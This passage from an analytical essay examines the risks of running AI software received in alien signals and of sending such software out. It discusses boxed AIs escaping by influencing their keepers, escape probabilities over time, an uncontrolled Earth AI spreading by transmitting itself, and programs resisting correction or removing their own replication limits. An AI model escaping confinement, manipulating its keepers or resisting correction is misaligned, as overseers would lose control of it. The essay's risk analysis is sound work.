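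The example also leaves out the option of waiting. If the 99 per cent chance of extinction over a century comes from a risk that is the same every year, the civilisation has a 63 per cent chance of surviving the first ten years. Running the program immediately has a 50 per cent chance of saving them, so spending those ten years studying it would be worthwhile if that raised the chance to more than 79 per cent. Waiting would not help if disaster were only weeks away.

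*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* applies similar reasoning to a civilisation that expects its own AI to be unfriendly. Avoiding alien signals is normally the best policy, but for such a civilisation listening is a last, desperate chance. The essay draws on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that we might prefer an alien AI that shares its makers' values to our own failed one, since we could as easily have been born as the aliens. This argument counts the aliens' success partly as ours, so someone who cares only about human survival would also need a reason to think that an AI loyal to its makers would spare us.

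If many recipients had the software, the most desperate or most trusting of them would in practice decide whether to run it. If 99 governments thought humanity had a 90 per cent chance of surviving without help and one thought it had a 1 per cent chance, that one government could run the program, and the consequences would affect everyone.

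## What a receiving civilisation could do about it

People who pick up a message can decline to run any software it contains, keep it from others, or avoid receiving such messages. The milder precautions are less burdensome, but they work only if everyone who has the message follows them.

### Reading without running

The mildest precaution is to study a message without running any program it contains. Hippke and Learned accept that a simple printed picture could do harm only through its meaning. A threat to make the Sun explode the next day could cause panic whether or not it was true, and a long text might demoralise its readers, but neither would give the sender control of a computer.

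Turchin proposes adding a rule to SETI protocols that nobody should run a program from a message, build a device it describes, or follow any instructions in it. The first two bans are clear enough to apply. The third, taken literally, would stop people from reading the message at all, since a reader who checks a primer's sample run by hand is already following the sender's commands.

If the receivers only read the message and never ran any of it, they could not unpack heavily compressed data, which requires running the sender's program, or ask a friendly AI questions. They could still study the AI's code. A thousand people working around the clock would need about six weeks to spend a minute on each of the 60 million instructions in a gigabyte of code. But if the payload resembled today's AI models, most of it would be numbers produced by training, and looking at them one at a time would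 reveal very little about what the model does.

The people decoding a signal might also not know what they are handling. In *Beyond the Beacon*, Garrett points out that a signal's content may emerge gradually, first as a regular structure, then as a stream of symbols, and only much later as a meaningful message. He also warns that AI models trained on human languages and images may produce a fluent interpretation that the signal doesn't support. People who trusted it might carry out instructions that the sender never gave.

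### Quarantine

Carrigan argued that SETI signals might need decontaminating and suggested analysing them on isolated computers. This is a good defence against a break-in, because a virus that took over such a machine could not spread to others. It would also cost a laboratory little, though it would have ruled out SETI@home.

Quarantine contains a program but doesn't make it safe to release. Safe release would require a test that picks out harmful programs, and the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no test can identify every virus without error. Suppose a checker could tell whether any program would spread. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and spreads only if the checker classifies it as harmless, so either classification would be wrong. A checker can avoid missing any virus by rejecting every program it can't prove safe, but such a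 checker would almost certainly reject a gigabyte of alien AI.

### Whether isolation must eventually fail

Hippke and Learned argue that isolation isn't enough either. They imagine a small government group that keeps a message secret and runs the AI in it on a computer on the Moon, with remote-controlled bombs ready to end the experiment at any time. But running the program brings no benefit unless somebody communicates with it, and they think a sufficiently intelligent program could use that communication to influence its keepers or, if word got out, the public. Since there is some chance of escape in any period, they conclude that the AI "will be free at some point of time".

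They say research shows that even well-designed isolation is useless. But one of the two papers they cite, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012), argued that a confined AI, though not particularly safe, is still safer than one that is free to act.

The conclusion that escape is inevitable also needs more than a chance of escape in each period. If pₙ is the chance that the program escapes in year n, having failed to do so before, the chance that it has escaped by the end of year N is

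1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

At 1 per cent a year, the cumulative chance reaches 63 per cent after a century and over 99 per cent after 500 years. But if the keepers stop the program after one year and never restart it, the cumulative chance stays at 1 per cent. It can also stay low forever if the yearly chance shrinks fast enough.

| Chance of escape in each year | After 1 year | After 100 years | If the program runs forever |
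|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% at first, then halving every year | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 1% | 5% | 100% |

Escape is certain in the long run only if the yearly chances of escape add up to infinity. They do in the last row, but the sum grows so slowly that the program would need about 10³⁰ years to reach a 50% chance of escaping.

The yearly chance of escape might fall as the keepers found and fixed weaknesses, but Hippke and Learned give reasons to expect it to rise, since secrets leak and a program that promises cures or salvation would gain supporters. A fixed end date is therefore safer than relying on the chance to fall, though people benefiting from the program would want to extend it. Everyone who had the program would also have to stop running it. If a hundred groups each ran it for one year, each with an independent 1 per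 cent chance of escape, the chance of at least one escape would again be 63 per cent.

Despite their argument, Hippke and Learned "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message. They do not calculate the risk or the benefit, and their advice leaves open whether anyone should run an AI contained in a message.

### The declaration of principles

The main guidance for astronomers who find a signal is a voluntary declaration that the International Academy of Astronautics adopted in 1989 and shortened in 2010. A group led by Garrett has now revised it. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group sent a draft to more than 350 people in August 2025 and received 30 responses, most of them favourable. According to *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026), the academy's SETI committee approved the final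 text in a vote between December 2025 and January 2026, and the board of trustees then adopted it.

Under the final text of the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles* (2026), dated 1 June, discoverers should first verify the signal, ideally through independent observations at several facilities, and need not disclose anything until they have confirmed it. They should then promptly inform the public, the scientific community and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Their peer-reviewed report should include the data and "any detected information content". They should also store all the data in at least two archives in different parts of the world, in a form that other scientists can use.

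The October 2024 draft had a stronger rule on replies than the 2010 declaration, and the August 2025 draft had a weaker one. The final text uses the wording of the September 2025 draft: "Pending the outcome of such consultations, no reply should be sent." The consultations should take place through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies.

This rule would help against a Bracewell probe that was trying to break in, because deliberate replies would give the probe feedback. It would help less against a program that people were already running, because the program would send its copies to other stars and the declaration covers only responses to the detection.

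The declaration has no rule about running programs that arrive in a message. It provides for later guidelines on best practice, and Garrett has asked for guidelines on signals with usable content. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) also announced a permanent sub-committee, with experts in social science, law and ethics, to advise on the longer-term consequences of a discovery.

Turchin wrote his proposals as additions to an earlier version, but they conflict with the new one in much the same way.

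| Subject | Declaration of 2026 | Turchin's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the message | Publish it with the data | Don't publish it in full, give it to other institutions or store it on a computer with an internet connection |
| Position of the source | Enable others to confirm the signal | Only the discoverers and a few trustees know it |
| Programs in the message | No rule | Nobody runs them |
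| The signal itself | Keep monitoring it and protect its frequency | If it is dangerous, jam it and ban further recording |
| Further searches | Continue | Postpone them until humanity has its own superintelligent AI or understands AI better, or concentrate them in one centre |

### Secrecy or openness

Turchin wants secrecy because if thousands of groups had a message, any one of them could run it. But astronomers have to share a signal's position and frequency to confirm that it is real, and they will probably do so before anyone knows what it contains. Garrett expects that in most realistic cases the raw data, or the means of getting them, will be widely available by the time anyone understands them. News of one candidate signal, blc1, which turned out to be radio interference, reached the press while researchers were still analysing it.

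Secrecy is even harder to keep if the signal repeats. Hippke and Learned think that people might manage to contain a message that reached one place once, but not one that kept arriving. A sender looking for hosts would have good reason to repeat the message. If the signal was strong, anyone with a suitable dish could record it. Recording a weaker signal would take a large dish or many small ones combined.

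Wisian and Traphagan proposed protecting SETI for a different reason. They feared that states would fight for sole access to a message, so they recommended guarding radio telescopes much like nuclear power plants and weapons laboratories. Wisian also called for binding treaties and for jointly run international observatories where no member could cut the others off from the data.

Wright and colleagues reply that the guards could cause the conflict they are meant to prevent. If a telescope suddenly got military-style security, other states might conclude that it had found something and start spying on it. Guarding the large telescopes would also leave unguarded thousands of commercial dishes that engineers could adapt. And the guards would be securing information rather than a physical thing such as uranium or a virus. The secrets of nuclear weapons leaked within a few years, less time than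 it takes to exchange messages with the nearest star.

Wright and colleagues recommend publishing raw data as soon as possible, without political approval. Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded search, already publishes much of its data. If every observatory did so routinely, other astronomers would notice when one stopped. States could also exchange researchers, and inspection has precedents. The Antarctic Treaty, for example, lets member countries send observers to one another's bases at any time. Wright and colleagues also support protecting the scientists, who might face harassment.

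This is a strong answer to the fear of a war over exclusive access, since no country has to fight for a message that every country has. It doesn't answer Turchin, because any of them can still run it. Garrett makes a similar point about companies. Some have large computers, advanced AI and their own networks of ground stations, but no obligation to disclose what they find. Even if nobody can monopolise the signal, each has an incentive to exploit it first. When *A Sign in Space* released its simulated message, the organisers had to take steps to head off commercial interest.

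Garrett still thinks that openness should be the default and that secrecy carries the greater risk, although nobody can recall a message once copies have spread. He is probably right about a strong, repeating signal, because secrecy would soon fail anyway. Secrecy might allow a few years to study the message, but it would create suspicion between states, and mistaken interpretations would get less checking. Restricting who can run the programs looks more practical than restricting who holds the message. The data could still be open, and the restrictions would be easier to enforce for a program that needed a large data centre than for one that anyone could run on a laptop.

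### Jamming the source

Turchin proposes that if people recognise a message as dangerous, a special satellite should drown it out with radio noise to keep it from anyone who has not yet recorded it. He also proposes banning people from owning the equipment needed to receive it.

Producing enough noise would be easy. The 100-bit-a-second radio link described earlier needs to deliver only about 10⁻²⁰ watts to a 100-metre dish. A one-kilowatt transmitter in geostationary orbit, radiating evenly in all directions, would put several hundred times as much power into that dish even if the dish pointed well away from the satellite. Three such satellites could cover nearly all of the inhabited Earth.

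Jamming would prevent astronomers from using that frequency and would reveal to everyone which frequency to investigate. A determined listener could record the jammer with a second antenna and subtract its noise, or put a receiver far out in space. Radio noise would not affect a laser signal or existing recordings. The jamming would also have to continue for as long as the sender kept transmitting, possibly for thousands of years. If the message repeated every year, as Turchin suggests, a one-year gap in the jamming would let a complete copy through.

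The ban on equipment would be even harder to enforce. Wright and colleagues observe that a receiver for one known signal looks like ordinary equipment for radio astronomy or satellite communication, so a government could hardly suppress such receivers without ending both activities.

### Destroying the recording

Hippke and Learned say that people who want no risk from a complex message would have to destroy it. Destroying the only copy would give complete protection from the program if the signal never returned. It would also erase any knowledge the message contained and the best evidence that the message had arrived.

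The declaration's archives would make this almost impossible, since at least two sites would hold the data in a form that scientists could copy. Even a small secret group might fail. If 20 people had access to the recording and each had a 5 per cent chance of keeping a private copy, the chance that no copy survived would be only 36 per cent. If the signal repeated, someone could record it again even after every copy had been destroyed.

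Hippke and Learned present the choice as destroying a complex message or taking the risk, but people could also store it without running it and return to it when they understood such programs better. However, somebody might take the program out and run it in any given year, so the risk of storing it accumulates over time, as the risk of escape does.

### Stopping the search

Turchin thinks the best protection would be to stop searching for alien signals until humanity has a superintelligent AI that could recognise an attack, which he expected to take only a few decades. During that time, people would lose the chance of a great discovery and perhaps of a useful warning. He thinks a pause is unlikely, because many independent groups want to search and few people share his concern. Panov told him that a pause would not work, and that a single controlled international programme would be more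 likely to enforce strict rules. But a single programme would also make it harder to obtain the independent confirmation that the declaration asks for.

Even if every SETI project stopped, astronomers might still find a signal. Garrett told Cooper that the discoverer will probably be someone looking for something else who notices an anomaly in the data. Large surveys, such as the one at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, make this more likely. That person might not know about the declaration, and might post the finding on social media before anyone had checked it.

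## What launching such software would risk

People could also send software of this kind, or lose control of an AI that then sends itself. Mistakes would be very hard to undo after launch.

### Calling a program back

Radio signals all travel at the same speed, so a correction sent after the program never catches up with it. If the senders transmit the correction t years later, it reaches each host t years after the program did, whether the host is 10 or 10,000 light-years away.

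A correction can overtake a craft. T years after launch, a craft moving at speed v has covered a distance vT, while a correction sent t years after launch has covered c(T − t). The distances are equal when

T = t/(1 − v/c)

If a craft travels at a tenth of the speed of light and a correction is sent at light speed 100 years after launch, the correction catches up 111 years after launch, about 11 light-years from home. A craft bound for a nearer star would already have arrived. The correction would take until 200 years after launch to reach a craft travelling at half the speed of light, and until 10,000 years after launch at 99 per cent. The craft also needs a working receiver, so a correction can't reach one that carries only a memory.

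The senders can't correct a flaw until they learn about it. Suppose a program reaches a host 100 light-years away and starts doing harm on the day it arrives. The news reaches the senders 200 years after they transmitted the program. If they send a correction that same day, it arrives in year 300, when the program has been running for 200 years.

A correction has a better chance of overtaking later copies, because each host takes time to send the program on. If each host takes 30 years, the program falls another 30 years behind a direct signal at every step. A correction sent 100 years after the program would then reach the fifth host in the chain before the program did. But the senders would have to transmit it to every star the copies might reach, and the hosts there would have to understand it.

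The program must also accept any correction its makers send. Ellery argues that self-replicating probes can't become obsolete, since their makers can broadcast new designs to them. That works for a probe that still obeys its makers. A program with flawed aims is harder to repair, because accepting new aims would stop it from achieving its current ones. It also can't safely accept corrections from just any sender, or a rival could take it over. It could check for a secret signature, but whoever controls the host computer could edit the check.

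A reader of Centauri Dreams compared self-replicating machines to tame animals, which stay tame only while people keep selecting for tameness. The reader warned that nobody could reverse the mistake if the machines went wild between the stars.

### Sagan and Newman's case for restraint

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) name the physicist Freeman Dyson, George Dyson's father, as perhaps one of the first scientists to worry publicly about unrestrained replicators, in a 1972 lecture. In 1983 Sagan and Newman used this worry to explain why nobody has seen self-replicating probes. They argued that unchecked probes would multiply until they had consumed a large share of the galaxy's raw materials, endangering their makers and every species they met, and that any civilisation able to build them would foresee this and refrain. Centauri Dreams notes that the argument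 depends on how fast the probes replicate, and that Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate than Tipler had.

*Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (Nicholson and Forgan, 2013) compares mutation, which Sagan and Newman also feared, to cancer, because a probe that had lost its original goals could fill the galaxy with malignant copies and destroy the life it was looking for. According to Science Frontiers, letter writers responding to Tipler similarly worried that radiation in space might alter a machine's program and so its objectives.

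Tipler argued in 1980 that evolution has produced many defences against harmful mutations without foresight, so machines designed by engineers, who can plan ahead, should have defences at least as good. Nicholson and Forgan agree that fear of mutation would not stop every civilisation from building probes.

Tipler's answer is convincing for accidental changes, especially in software, where error correction takes little computation. But error correction would not fix a mistake in the original design, which perfect copying would reproduce on every host.

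A ban would also be hard to enforce. In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) doubts that a galaxy-wide moratorium on self-replicating probes would hold, because civilisations are not united and a few individuals may eventually be able to build the forbidden technology. A ban on software would be even harder to enforce, because sending software takes much less energy and equipment than launching a probe like Freitas's.

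Sagan and Newman's argument fails to explain the absence of probes if even one capable civilisation disagrees with it. It is much better as advice to a possible sender, who can follow it whatever others do.

### Mutated probes that eat other probes

Forgan tested a suggestion that mutated probes might prey on the others and keep their numbers down. For a probe that needs refined metal, another probe is a convenient source. He placed 500 stars in a ring around the galaxy's centre, between about 23,000 and 33,000 light-years out, and joined them with the shortest network that connects them all. Ignoring traffic between stars, the number of ordinary probes R and predators P at each star changes as follows:

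dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − aRP

dP/dt = eRP − mP

Here b is the birth rate of ordinary probes, K is the largest number the star can support, a is the rate at which predators eat them, e is the predators' growth rate and m is their death rate. Forgan counted probes in thousands and time in millions of years. In his main run b was 0.6, K was 20, a was 1.333, and e and m were both 1.

Predator numbers at each star stop changing when R equals m/e, which is 1, meaning a thousand ordinary probes. The predator population then settles at about 430. Without predators, each star would have 20,000 ordinary probes, so predation removes 95 per cent of them. But about half a million remain across the 500 stars, and Forgan concluded that predation doesn't explain why we see no probes. When he greatly reduced the traffic between stars, the populations took 200 to 400 million years to settle but reached similar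 totals. When he let the birth rate vary from star to star, the totals kept oscillating, with a main period of about 9 million years.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, objected that Forgan's predators starve without prey, whereas a mutated probe could presumably still mine asteroids. Chen and colleagues added these raw materials to the equations, along with a small, steady rate at which ordinary probes turn into predators. As long as the predators can multiply on raw materials alone, their numbers rise until they consume ordinary probes faster than those can reproduce. The original probes die out, and the mutants spread about as fast as the originals would have. A civilisation that launched harmless explorers could therefore fill the galaxy with predators.

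Wiley argued that predators would struggle to catch explorers that always move outward at the same top speed. Ellery thinks that the roughly 24 generations needed to fill the galaxy are too few for predators to evolve, and that error correction would prevent them anyway.

Several of Forgan's assumptions fail for software. In his model every star can support thousands of replicators, but software can use only inhabited ones. Software also has no need to consume other replicators, because memory that holds a rival program is no more useful to it than empty memory.

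Competition carries over because hosts are scarce. An occupied host has already deciphered a primer and built an emulator, and may have a large transmitter, so it would be an excellent target for a modified copy. Chen and colleagues' model fits this better than Forgan's because the modified copy could use both new and occupied hosts. The modifications would probably come from hosts who rewrote the program, not from copying errors.

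### A limit on the number of generations

Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes a limit borrowed from human cells. The protective caps on a cell's chromosomes, called telomeres, get shorter each time it divides, and after roughly 50 divisions it stops. Ellery would give each probe's memory a similar tail of blank cells, one for every generation still allowed. Replication would then go like this:

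1. The parent physically removes one blank cell from its tail.
2. A second counter controls how many offspring the parent makes in that generation, normally two.
3. The parent builds a blank memory for each offspring, with the same shortened tail.
4. It copies its instructions into the new memory.

Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* quotes a simpler version from Ellery, in which the copier always skips the cell it starts on, so each copy is one cell shorter.

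If every machine makes two offspring per generation and keeps working, the population triples each generation. Thirteen generations give 3¹³, or about 1.6 million machines. For the whole galaxy, Ellery allows 24 generations and 424 billion machines, but 3²⁴ is only 282 billion. His number is larger because he adds up the totals for all the generations, which counts the older machines repeatedly.

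Ellery himself points out that if the second counter fails, a machine can produce offspring without limit, much as a cancer cell does. As a last defence, he suggests a stored virus that would ruin a machine's neural networks if the machine started a third offspring. Growing from one machine to 1.6 million takes about 1.6 million copyings, so even if the counter failed only once in a million copyings, the chance of at least one failure would be 80 per cent.

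Chen and colleagues advise against a related safeguard, a "kill" code that shuts down a probe once it has mutated too far. Linking self-recognition to feeding might let one mutation damage both, and could produce predators that eat only the original probes. The population would then oscillate or level off instead of growing exponentially. They count this as a failure because they want the probes to spread, but a sender worried about safety might prefer it.

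Ellery chose a physical tail because it is more robust than a number in memory. Software sent by signal has to use a number, which each copy would reduce by one. A single bit copied wrongly could change 1 (00001 in binary) to 17 (10001), allowing 16 extra generations. Spare copies and checksums make such errors extremely rare, though each host would need to calculate a new checksum when the number changed.

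Selection is harder to guard against, because after 13 generations every copy with a working counter has stopped replicating, and any copy still spreading must have lost its counter. The descendants of one such copy could multiply without limit if its reproduction number were above 1.

The hosts are the biggest problem, because they control the emulator and can read the program. They could change the limit on doublings from 13 to 1,000, or forward their original recording without lowering it. Suppose a line starts with one host and doubles 13 times, occupying 16,383 hosts in total. If each host had a one in a thousand chance of removing the limit, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 13 million.

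An intelligent program might also remove its own limit. Ellery proposes storing a probe's control system in read-only memory so that the probe can't learn to bypass its instructions, but in an emulator the hosts decide what is read-only. A counter would guard against some accidents but would not stop a determined host or program. It would be safer to send a program that can't copy itself, because a host could still add that ability but would have to do the work itself.

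### What the hosts could suffer, and how they might respond

If the senders deceive the hosts into running a program, it uses the hosts' computers without their consent, just as a break-in would, because the hosts have not agreed to what it really does. Even when the invitation is honest, only the group that runs the program has agreed to it, and that group has no authority to accept the risk for everyone else on the planet.

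A sender could describe the program first and transmit it only on request. This would delay delivery by 20 years for a host 10 light-years away and by 200 years for one 100 light-years away. The sender would learn something about the hosts in the meantime, though it might hear from only one faction.

Well-meant software could also leave its hosts unable to run their own systems. Suppose they let it manage their electricity supply and it does so perfectly for 50 years, until few of them remember how. If it then failed, they would depend on code that nobody on their planet had written, and a radio message might take a century to reach its makers.

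The hosts might also misread the sender's intentions. Nicholson and Forgan warn that if thousands of probes reached an inhabited system at about the same time, its people might take them for an attack and panic. A civilisation that received the same program from several neighbouring stars at once could draw the same conclusion.

Retaliation depends partly on whether the victims know whom to blame. Ellery told Universe Today that a civilisation can't tell where a von Neumann probe came from but knows exactly where a signal came from. This is true of the first transmission, but a forwarded copy can be traced only to the host that last sent it. Victims might therefore strike a neighbour that was itself a victim, unless the message identified its original makers.

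A host 10 light-years away could get harmful software back to us as soon as 20 years after the launch. Hippke and Learned observe that a malicious message would cost an attacker less than battleships. By studying the original program, its victims would also learn a good deal about its makers' computers.

Software that damaged an alien civilisation would give the survivors a new motive to invade Earth. Ellery considers the usual fears about messaging aliens weak and, following an earlier writer, argues that deliberate messages are no more likely to provoke an invasion than the radio signals that already leak from Earth. But those signals do not harm their recipients, so the comparison does not extend to software that does.

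### Warning others about an AI from Earth

An AI might launch such software from Earth without any human deciding to. The LessWrong post *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* argues that an AI beyond human control would try to expand as fast as possible, and that the fastest way would be to transmit itself to other civilisations. The post proposes that people send a warning while they still control the transmitters. The warning would advise recipients not to run or build anything based on messages from Earth until they had somehow verified that no malicious AI was in charge here.

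Timing makes recall very difficult, but it helps a warning. A warning sent ten years before the AI transmits itself reaches every host ten years before the AI does. If recipients obey the warning, the AI also has to send ships. In the post's discussion, a defender of the plan calculates that a ship travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light would reach Andromeda about 280,000 years after the warning, which would leave plenty of time to prepare defences.

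The post also claims benefits for humanity. An AI that expected to spread more slowly would gain less from taking over Earth, so it might be slightly less willing to risk trying. The message could also ask aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well, which would give the AI a reason to keep people alive. Both effects depend on the AI thinking it reasonably likely that someone has received the message and will act on it. One commenter thought the warning might instead make the AI hurry.

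Other commenters doubted that the message would help anyone, because only civilisations at roughly our stage would benefit, and that stage may last just a couple of centuries. More advanced ones would presumably know about dangerous AI already, while less advanced ones could not receive the message. The reply was that sending it costs little and the possible benefit is enormous. But by the same reasoning, unlikely harms also matter, such as attracting an attacker or, as another commenter suggested, giving aliens the idea of building an artificial mind.

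The cost of transmission depends greatly on the target. One commenter asked what 50 million dollars could send to Andromeda. With the ideal 100-metre dishes assumed earlier, that money would buy enough electricity to send about 2,300 bits, slightly more than the Arecibo message, and a one-megawatt transmitter would take 57 years to send them. If the recipients had a dish 10 kilometres across, the same money would pay for 23 million bits. Sending the whole of CosmicOS to the nearest star would use a few cents' worth of electricity if a 100-metre dish there were pointed at the Sun.

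The post suggests CosmicOS as a possible language for the warning, but CosmicOS teaches largely through programs, so recipients would have to work through code from Earth before learning that they should never run it. Verification would also be difficult, because an AI that controlled the transmitters could send a message withdrawing the warning. Recipients who strictly obeyed the warning would ignore that message, but they would also ignore a friendly civilisation, a drawback that the post accepts.

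### Rules for transmitting

No treaty deals specifically with messages to other civilisations. Governments license radio transmitters mainly to prevent interference, not to control the content of messages sent into space. Spacecraft face somewhat stricter rules. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to authorise and supervise private activities in space and to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds. In practice, governments have applied the contamination rule to microbes rather than software.

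The International Academy of Astronautics' voluntary declaration restricts only replies to a detected signal, so it does not cover a program sent to a star where no signal has been detected. One participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that a private group could send the warning without anyone's agreement, and the same is true of a self-replicating program. In *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Brin calls for patience, discussion and proper risk analysis before anyone transmits.

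Hippke and Learned write that "we should certainly not transmit any code." They recommend sending a plain-text encyclopaedia, pictures and music instead, in formats simple enough that recipients don't need an advanced computer, because recipients could not make a complex message safe, however friendly its senders were. Sending the Ella chatbot in the 2003 Cosmic Call went against this advice, and sending CosmicOS would too.

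Following the advice would make messages longer, because senders could not use compression that requires a program to unpack. It would also rule out an envoy like Minsky's that could answer questions. These drawbacks are modest for a sender who can't take back a mistake. Plain text still carries some risk, since an encyclopaedia that explained how to build and train an AI could lead its readers to make a dangerous program themselves.
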